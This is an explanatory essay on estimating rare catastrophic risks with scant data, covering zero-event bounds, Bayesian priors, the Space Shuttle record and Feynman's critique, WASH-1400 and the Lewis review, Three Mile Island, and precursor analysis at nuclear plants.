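# How regulators assess rare catastrophes when there is little or no data, from nuclear reactors to advanced AI

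## What a data gap is and what a record without accidents can show

Risk assessment means working out what can go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. For common accidents, assessors can count past cases. Insurers know how often cars crash because so many do. Rare catastrophes leave too few cases to count. Reactors have melted down only a few times, and some of the attacks that governments fear most have never happened, but a regulator who must license a plant, a laboratory or an advanced AI system cannot wait for more data. Some regulators and developers instead model how failures of individual parts could combine to cause an accident, or ask experts for their judgement. Others prescribe how engineers must design and test, argue from physics, or accept a firm's own estimate of its risk.

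A data gap is missing evidence that a risk estimate needs. People first try to fill it with the fact that no accident has happened so far. A record without accidents is evidence, and simple arithmetic can measure its strength, but it is usually much weaker evidence than the owner of the record thinks.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed the definition of risk that engineers still learn. An assessor answers what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. The risk is the set of all these triplets.

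Many people shorten this to "probability times consequence", but Kaplan and Garrick objected. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same product as the certainty of one death, though people would not treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the full set and draw it as a curve. They ordered the scenarios by damage, added up the probabilities starting from the worst, and plotted the chance of at least a given amount of harm. For a catastrophe, the part of the curve that matters is the far end, where there is little or no data.

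The definition relies on a finite list of scenarios, but things can go wrong in infinitely many ways. Critics of an early study of reactor accidents had raised this objection, and Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding an "other" category for everything the assessor has not thought of. They argued that assessors can reason about its probability as they would any other, because they always have one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario of that kind has occurred yet. If one had, it would be on the list. They also pointed out that the lists for alternatives to reactors are incomplete too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to reject reactors. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current university textbook, still teaches the triplet with this extra category.

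Both replies are correct but limited. One list may be more complete than another, because when a technology has a century of mishaps behind it, more of the unexpected kinds of accident have already happened. The method also yields only a frequency for the "other" category. The triplet requires a figure for damage too, and the fact that an unimagined accident has not happened does not show how bad it would be.

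### How evidence goes missing

Sometimes accidents have happened, but too few to estimate their rate precisely. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews. That is an average of 1 loss in 67.5 flights, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, a nearly thirtyfold range, even though 135 flights is a long history for a spacecraft.

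In other cases the event has never happened. When commercial airlines were young, somebody proposed selling insurance against mid-air collisions, although there had been none. Markus Gesmann, an insurance researcher, told the story at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). A simple statistical model put the chance of a collision at about 14% in any one year, and between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths each, or 18% a year. The figures are close, but an anecdote that a speaker picks because the forecast came true is weak support for the method, and air traffic in 2015 was very different from air traffic in 1955.

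Plentiful data can also come from conditions that no longer hold. Insurers have enormous amounts of data on past weather, but Gesmann said climate change has cast doubt on the results of models based on it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a country whose stable past may not reflect its present risk of revolution. Assessors usually turn to surrogate data, which they take from experience with something similar and adjust to fit the case. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for instance, drew on experience with the reactors in the US Navy's early submarines. The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement, and people with an interest in the result can argue that the surrogate does not apply.

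Scenarios that nobody has listed leave the deepest gap, because an assessor cannot tell which data are missing. The histories of launch vehicles give some indirect evidence of its size. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares each vehicle's early loss rate with the part of it that came from known risks. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers built in great haste, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, whose builders had replaced the parts that failed in an earlier rocket. On all of these vehicles, the chance of a loss halved after about 40 flights, as each failure exposed a cause that engineers could then remove. The multipliers are crude, and they combine risks that nobody knew of with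 risks that people knew of but underrated. Still, they give an assessor a better starting figure for the "other" category than leaving it blank.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose an activity has gone through n trials without a failure, and suppose that each trial carries the same unknown chance p of failing, independently of the rest. The chance of getting through all n is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprise. The zero-event bound is the largest p that the run does not make too surprising, and "too surprising" conventionally means a probability below 5%. So one solves

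(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and since the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is about 3/n. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%.

A regulator can also use the formula to work out how long a record without failures must be to support a given claim. Showing at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If even one of those trials fails, they no longer support the claim at that confidence level. This is the basic reason testing alone cannot establish that a catastrophe is very rare.

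The bound is the highest accident rate consistent with the record, so quoting it as an estimate will usually greatly overstate the risk. It also holds only if the trials are independent and equally risky. If the operator pushes the machine harder next year, last year's accident-free record does not bound next year's accident rate.

### What a prior adds

Decision-makers often want an estimate of p rather than an upper bound, and the record alone can't provide one. To get an estimate using Bayes' theorem, the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p that expresses what she believes before seeing the data. She multiplies the prior at each value by the probability of the data given that value, then rescales the results to add up to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

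For somebody who claims to know nothing, statisticians often recommend the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2). In effect it adds half a failure and half a success to the record. After n trials without a failure the mean of the posterior is 0.5/(n + 1). Another common choice, the uniform prior, treats every value of p as equally likely and adds one failure and one success, so the mean becomes 1/(n + 2). Both priors have a claim to express ignorance, and they disagree:

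| Trials without a failure | 95% zero-event bound | Mean with Jeffreys prior | Mean with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

With five trials, the choice of prior shifts the estimate by six percentage points. (The uniform prior's estimate, one in seven, happens to equal the collision insurers' 14%.) With a thousand trials, the shift is too small to matter for most purposes, but the ratio between the two estimates stays close to two as long as no failure occurs. That difference is acceptable when only the order of magnitude matters. Priors that express strong opinions are a more serious problem, and the Space Shuttle provides an example.

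The posterior also separates two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell explains with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the outcome of the throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More throws reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick made much the same distinction, using "frequency" for the rate one would find by repeating the activity many times and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence about that rate. In their view, a lack of data does not rule out using probability, because probability is meant for that situation.

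That is a good answer to people who refuse to estimate at all, but the estimate may still be poor. Epistemic uncertainty includes model uncertainty, which is the possibility that the model or argument behind the number is wrong, and a posterior for p can hide that possibility completely.

### The Space Shuttle

By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Based on the 24 earlier flights alone, the zero-event bound on the chance of losing a crew was 11.7% per flight, or about 1 in 9. An estimate using the Jeffreys prior had a mean of 2% and a 95% upper limit of 7.6%.

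Estimates of the risk differed widely within the programme. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, he remarked, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. There is some doubt about the official figure. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director of shuttle operations recalled it ten years later as 1 in 10,000, which is still far below the engineers' estimate. The director also said that a study for NASA immediately after the accident had put the risk at 1 in 78.

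The 24 flights could not settle the quarrel. At 1 in 100,000 a run of 24 successes is all but certain, and at 1 in 100 it still has a 79% chance. The clean record therefore favoured the managers over the engineers by odds of about 1.3 to 1, which is next to nothing. Feynman made the point without the formula: a string of perfect flights shows only that the failure rate is probably less than one in the number of flights so far. (That is a looser bound than the usual one, at about 63% confidence.)

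Each opinion can be treated as a prior, with the engineers' view counted as one failure in 100 imaginary flights and the managers' as one in 100,000. After 24 successes, the engineers' estimate would fall to 1 in 124, while the managers' would hardly change. After the loss of *Challenger* on the 25th flight, the engineers' estimate would rise to about 1 in 62 and the managers' to about 1 in 50,000. A prior that still gives odds of 1 in 50,000 after such a loss ought to rest on a very large body of evidence, and NASA had none. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same assessment of risk, but the assessments at NASA differed by a factor of a thousand. Feynman suggested that the managers either wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme or sincerely believed their figure because they and their engineers hardly communicated.

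Better evidence was available than the 24 successes. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early failures of new designs and lowered the rate to perhaps 1 in 50. He thought special care over parts and inspection could bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle launch used two such rockets. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, whereas on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Differences between a surrogate and the real system are a reason to adjust the estimate, as Feynman did, but NASA discarded the record and kept the conclusion it wanted.

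The flights had also produced warnings. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on several flights hot gas had eroded them or leaked past. These were precursors, real events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe. The chance of a disaster is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance that the rest follows. A short record with no disasters can still contain enough precursors to help estimate the chance of the first step. NASA instead took the erosion as a sign of safety. On one earlier flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor left, because the designer meant the beam not to crack. Paté-Cornell finds the same reasoning before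 the 2010 BP well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew took comfort from several near misses because none had ended in disaster.

If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million. The engineers' figure fits the record well, but an average over thirty years hides how the risk changed. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA analyst put the older designs back into the agency's last and fullest risk model and calculated the risk at various points in the programme. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after each of the two accidents, and by the end it was lower by almost a factor of ten. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the figures of 1 in 12 for the first flight and then 1 in 10.

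| Chance of loss per flight | Whose figure | Chance of 24 clean flights at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management, from Feynman | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | NASA before *Challenger*, from the Los Angeles Times | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers, from Feynman | 79% |
| 1 in 67.5 | Final record, 2 losses in 135 flights | 70% |
| 1 in 12 | First flight in hindsight, from Benjamin and colleagues | 12% |
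| 1 in 10 | Early flights in hindsight, from Benjamin and colleagues | 8% |

If the hindsight figures are right, the engineers were also too optimistic, by a factor of eight to ten, and NASA was lucky to reach its 25th flight. The hindsight model may instead give too much weight to the causes of the two accidents, because its builders knew about both. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. Every figure in the first column falls within the zero-event bound of 11.7%, which can be calculated without any engineering analysis.

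Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a careful analyst could have known at the time by removing the lessons of the two accidents from the model. They found that the real risk before the 25th flight, 1 in 10 in hindsight, was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have shown. On their figures, the assessed risk would have been near 1 in 50, which is twice the working engineers' figure and two thousand times the managers'. Compared with the hindsight figure, the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of ten thousand.

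### Rules, thresholds and adjectives

A regulator can try to control a risk without estimating it. Under a deterministic requirement, a system must withstand a specified event or pass a specified test, regardless of how likely the event is. Feynman describes a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule of this kind, which NASA seems to have adopted at first for the Shuttle's main engines. The rule can be applied without knowing a failure rate, and it requires two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time that the certificate will allow.

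Judgement still enters through the definition of failure. The FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. The Shuttle's blades did crack, and the earliest known cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. It was later argued that only a complete fracture was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

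Regulators often combine such rules in layers. This approach, called defence in depth, aims to ensure that no single failure or mistaken estimate leads to disaster, and it depends on the layers being independent. The Shuttle, for example, carried four main computers running identical programs. This protected against a broken computer, but an error in the program would have been present in all four. A separate fifth computer stood by for ascent and descent.

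A probabilistic requirement instead sets a threshold for estimated risk, above which the activity may not go ahead or needs more safeguards. Because no feasible number of trials can verify a very low threshold, compliance depends on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios and estimates the probability and consequences of each. Analysts commonly use fault trees to trace failures back to their causes and event trees to trace them forward to their outcomes. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that a regulator should require a margin between the modelled risk and the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100 and experience suggests that the true risk of a new system is five times the modelled risk, the modelled risk must be 1 in 500 or lower.

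Estimates also differ in form. A quantitative estimate is a number or a range, and a qualitative one is an adjective such as "low" or "remote". A semi-quantitative estimate places a risk in a band, for example a likelihood score from one to five, where each step represents a factor of ten. Paté-Cornell objects that people cannot compare risks consistently using adjectives, and that adjectives leave out dependencies, such as a flood that disables every backup at once. Bands make comparison easier, but two risks in the same band can differ almost tenfold, and adding their scores does not give their combined risk.

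According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, a contractor calculated during the Apollo programme that the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home was "less than 5 percent", and the experience strengthened NASA's preference for careful design over quantitative analysis. That reaction is understandable, since Apollo succeeded, but it let one poor calculation discredit quantitative analysis in general. Managers still needed a figure, and the one they used looked like a measurement but wasn't based on any. Requiring a number is a safeguard only if someone also checks where it came from. The same applies to expert elicitation, the structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities.

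### Gaps that count as zero

The most damaging way to handle a data gap is to leave it out of the total, which counts the unknown risk as zero. Suppose that ten solvents contaminate a site and toxicologists have tested four of them. An assessor who adds up only the known risks has treated the other six as harmless, although nobody claimed that they were. The total looks complete, and a reader cannot tell which solvents passed their tests and which were never tested.

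Regulators have many opportunities to make this error. *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 review by the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council of risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refers to a lack of basic toxicology information on many chemicals. Scientific American's *National Academy Says* quotes the review committee on the need to assess "many unevaluated chemicals in the marketplace". The error also discourages testing. If an untested substance adds nothing to the total, its maker gains nothing by paying for a test that can only raise the figure.

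The committee's remedy was to use defaults, which are assumptions that the assessor relies on until somebody produces better evidence. It recommended that the EPA assume by default that the response to a chemical is linear at low doses, so that even a small dose carries a small risk. It also recommended a default for differences between people, and suggested that a person near the sensitive end of the population is about 10 to 50 times as sensitive as the median. These defaults are guesses with some scientific support, and they will be too strict for some chemicals and too lax for others. But they are visible, and they give a firm that thinks its product is safer than the default implies a reason to investigate.

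The EPA already uses defaults for some gaps. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency put online the values it assumes for new chemicals when it lacks specific information, such as how much residue stays in process equipment before cleaning. Those values cover release and exposure. If nobody has tested whether a chemical is toxic, the assessor still needs a default for the harm itself, because leaving it blank would make the calculated risk zero.

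## Nuclear reactors: estimating a meltdown from the failure of parts

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of the split uranium atoms keep decaying. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel in the core melts, and only melting fuel can release radioactivity in very large amounts. Regulators therefore want to know how many core meltdowns to expect per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. When the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s, there was no operating record from which to estimate that rate.

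The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, published WASH-740, its first major study of reactor accidents, in 1957. Its analysts assumed that half the core escaped in the worst weather from a plant with no containment building, and estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage. They had little more than opinions about the probability of such an accident, and these ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor-year. That range was too wide to base decisions on, so the AEC relied on deterministic requirements instead. Designers had to show, for example, that a plant would survive the sudden rupture of its largest cooling pipe.

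### From pumps and valves to a core melt

In 1972 the AEC began a study to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. The study's director, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed to calculate the frequency of meltdowns from the failure rates of components. Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the AEC, agreed but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Sixty people worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400.

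Rasmussen's team started each event tree with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe. They then asked whether the electric power, the emergency cooling, the systems that trap radioactivity and the containment building would work, and the tree branched with each answer. To find the chance that one of these systems would fail, they drew a fault tree, which traced the failure back through pumps, valves, operators and maintenance crews to failures whose rates had been measured. Where there was too little data from reactors, the team used rates for similar parts in other industries. This method lets an analyst estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it has never failed before.

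Suppose a cooling pipe at a hypothetical plant breaks on average once in 1,000 years. The plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The frequency of a meltdown by this route is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million per year. That is too rare to observe directly, so engineers calculate it from failures they can observe, such as pumps failing to start.

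Now suppose that 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps together. A technician may have set both controls wrongly, or both power cables may run through a tray that catches fire. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Each pump's own failures then have a probability of 0.0095, so the chance that both fail separately is 0.0095², or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.00059, nearly six times the first answer. A third pump barely improves it:

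| Emergency pumps | Chance that all fail | Melts per year by this route |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Two, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Three, independent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Three, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Because of it, adding a third pump cuts the risk by only about 15%, instead of the hundredfold reduction expected if the pumps were independent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 5%, which is the hardest number in the calculation to measure. The danger lies in dependencies that analysts leave out of the tree. They can include some, as Rasmussen's team did when it deleted the branches on which the power failed and the pumps worked, because emergency pumps cannot run without electricity.

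The team estimated the frequency of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They calculated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen once in 100 million reactor-years. Commercial reactors of the same type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. The zero-event bound on that record is 1.5% per reactor-year, 300 times the team's estimate, so the record contributed almost nothing to the estimate. The team left sabotage out of the total because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

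### The Lewis review

In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing reported that the AEC's own regulatory staff thought some of the consequence calculations were optimistic but were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. In its press release for the final report, the NRC said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Outside critics were much less impressed. After members of Congress complained, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and past defenders of the study.

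Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged event and fault trees to be sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the meltdown estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small, but they could not say by how much.

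Lewis and colleagues objected most to the calculation for the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails to insert about 1 time in 10,000. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together, Rasmussen's team made two extreme models. If the rods failed independently, the chance was 1 in a trillion. If one rod's failure caused the others to fail 1% of the time, it was 1 in a million. The team multiplied the two answers and took the square root, which gives 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would be 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". The lower estimate was absurdly low, and there was no reason to think the truth lay halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

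NRC staff had since found a better method, based on a single real failure. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, the whole emergency shutdown system was found not to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If crews test the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is about 6 in 100,000. This is four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

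Other errors made the estimate too low in some respects and too high in others. The team had studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100. One accident sequence at Peach Bottom was ten times less likely because of an automatic pump trip that many other reactors lacked. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. But the team had also overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising and by using cautious values for many inputs, out of regulatory habit.

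An understated error band is more than a fault of presentation, because it lowers the average as well. Rasmussen's team described most quantities with a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and quoted the median. If the 95th percentile is f times the median, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(f)/1.645.

With f = 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median, so a median of 1 in 20,000 gives a mean of about 1 in 12,000. With f = 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median, and the same median gives a mean of about 1 in 2,400. An assessor who wants the expected number of accidents needs the mean.

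The industry's consultants disagreed with the reviewers about the estimate but mostly agreed that its uncertainty range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the mean in WASH-1400 was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with reactor experience, cites a milder criticism from a report for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. That report found the bounds "perhaps understated" but not necessarily "greatly" so.

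On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. Its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The attached orders allowed staff to use the method to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but not to make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Staff could estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. The Commission also supported wider use of PRA, subject to the reviewers' reservations.

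### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but very little radioactivity got out.

The accident at Three Mile Island supported the ranking of dangers in WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a shutdown) mattered a great deal, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident involved all three. It also supported the team's claim that a meltdown would not necessarily harm many people. The team had expected a molten core to eventually melt through the floor of the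 containment building, but at Three Mile Island the core never left its steel vessel.

The reviewers had counted human adaptability as a hidden margin of safety because operators had saved the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama during a fire in 1975. But at Three Mile Island, the operators' intervention turned a leak into a partial meltdown. Operators can prevent an accident or make one worse, and neither the team nor the reviewers knew how to quantify either effect.

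American commercial reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one in that time would be about 2%. At the top of the published range, 1 in 4,000, it would be about 11%. The accident is evidence for a higher frequency, though one accident can't settle the matter. The Three Mile Island reactor also came from a different manufacturer than either of the plants in the study, the kind of variation the reviewers had warned about.

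### What weight the number carries

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, which defined for the first time how safe was safe enough. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. WASH-1400 estimated an American's chance of dying in an accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, which would make the first goal about 1 in 1.6 million a year. NRC staff came to use a simpler substitute, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage is the modern term and covers severe overheating as well as melting. The goals are a general guide for the NRC's rules, and an operator does not have to prove that its plant meets them to keep its licence.

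Meanwhile, the NRC redid the calculation for five plants in a report known as NUREG-1150. The agency expected the results to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents, so its research staff sought outside review before they finished. The reviewers included a committee led by Herbert Kouts, who had also served on Lewis's group. According to the NRC, the committee called the work "a good report" and praised the staff for consulting people who had not worked on it.

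In a policy statement of 1995, the Commission called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in a way that complemented deterministic requirements and supported defence in depth. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, turned this into a procedure for operators who want to change something at a plant, such as how often they test a pump. The operator calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency:

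| Increase per reactor-year | How NRC staff treat the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Very small, and staff will consider it even without a full calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Staff will consider it if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Staff will not normally consider it |

A parallel scale for large early releases of radioactivity is ten times stricter. Whatever the estimated risk, the change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the operator seeks an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins and be monitored. Regulators therefore cannot accept a change that removes a layer of protection just because its estimated risk is low, and they will normally reject one with a high estimated risk even if it meets every other requirement.

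The guide relies on differences between two calculations for the same plant, the use of PRA that the Lewis group trusted most. If an analyst misjudges a valve's failure rate by a factor of three, the error may affect the "before" and "after" figures alike. But if both calculations omit a hazard, the change could weaken protection against it and the calculated difference would still be zero.

The Union of Concerned Scientists took up this weakness in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, accusing the NRC of approving cuts in safety margins based on incomplete and inaccurate assessments and urging it to stop. It objected that the assessments assumed that ageing caused no damage and that reactor vessels could not fail, although embrittlement of the vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down. They also assumed that workers made fewer mistakes than experience showed.

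### Precursors

In September 1977, a year and a half before Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. Nobody made sure the crew at Three Mile Island learned of the incident.

Lewis and colleagues had calculated how often such precursors should occur. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, the accident has a chance of 1 in a million. The first two failures will occur together about a hundred times for every accident. A common cause can remove these warnings by making all three failures happen at once. The reviewers wanted the NRC to analyse precursors in the same way as imagined accidents, and in 1979 the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor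 programme to do so.

An analyst in the programme takes the plant's event tree, treats whatever actually failed as certain to fail, and leaves everything else at its usual probability. This gives the chance that the event would have led to core damage. In the made-up plant above, suppose that the pipe breaks and the first pump fails. If the pumps were independent, the chance of a meltdown would be the second pump's 1 in 100. If 5% of failures are shared, it is about 6%, because whatever disabled the first pump may also have disabled the second. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the calculated chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

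The method can mislead an analyst who ignores how things fail. Rasmussen's team applied it to the Browns Ferry fire, which had burned through cables and disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. Seven of eleven relief valves failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, because operators had used them so often that their shared tank of compressed air ran out. That left a single small pump to supply the reactor with water until workers repaired the valves. The team put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 300, treating the failure time of the last four valves as random, with an average of five and a half hours. This implies a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the core was hotter. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 on the next. Lewis's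 group declined to say whether the fire had been a near miss.

In another case, at Davis-Besse in 2002, workers found during a refuelling shutdown that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only the thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressure. No pipe had burst and no pump had been needed, so the analysts had to estimate how likely it was that the lid would have given way within the year and that emergency cooling would then have failed. The NRC's final estimate of the chance of both was about 6 in 1,000, sixty times the yearly benchmark of 1 in 10,000. A 20% chance of a rupture and a 3% chance of failed cooling would give that figure, but so would many other pairs, and no one had data on how long a bare lining lasts.

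A few months earlier, NRC staff had been ready to order the plant to shut down by the end of 2001 to look for cracks in the lid. They let it run until mid-February instead, partly because of a risk estimate. The model behind that estimate included cracked nozzles but not a hole in the lid.

### Predictions against the record

Adding up precursors gives another estimate of how often cores melt, but this estimate was disputed too. In 1982 Science Applications, the firm that had earlier called WASH-1400 too pessimistic, concluded from precursors that the report's meltdown frequencies were too low. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the firm's new figures were too high by a factor of 30.

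By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, enough to expect one melt at the rate in WASH-1400. The number that happened depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Melts | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial water-cooled reactors, about 4,500 reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 4,500 |
| World, accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
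| World, cores: as above, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| World, adding four early partial melts | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

The last row adds four accidents in which some fuel melted, one at Fermi 1 in Michigan, one at Lucens in Switzerland and two at Saint-Laurent in France. Defenders of the estimate can fairly object that these plants, like Chernobyl, were not of the type that Rasmussen studied, and that a single American accident is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 180,000.

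Fukushima is harder to set aside, because its reactors were water-cooled and broadly similar to Peach Bottom's. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 8%. The chance of five or more melts would be 0.4% if they were independent, but one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima by disabling the reactors' power supplies, a common-cause failure across a whole site. Rasmussen's team had rated tsunamis a negligible risk, because coastal plants had to be able to withstand the largest waves expected.

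Safety has probably improved since 1979, and no American power reactor has had a meltdown in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years since then. That record gives a zero-event bound of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. Verifying the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 by experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or more than three centuries for a fleet of about 95 reactors.

### Designs that have never run

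Companies now want to build reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, and most of these designs have little or no commercial history. Some of the old risk measures do not apply to them. For example, core melt frequency is not a meaningful measure for molten-salt reactors whose fuel is already liquid.

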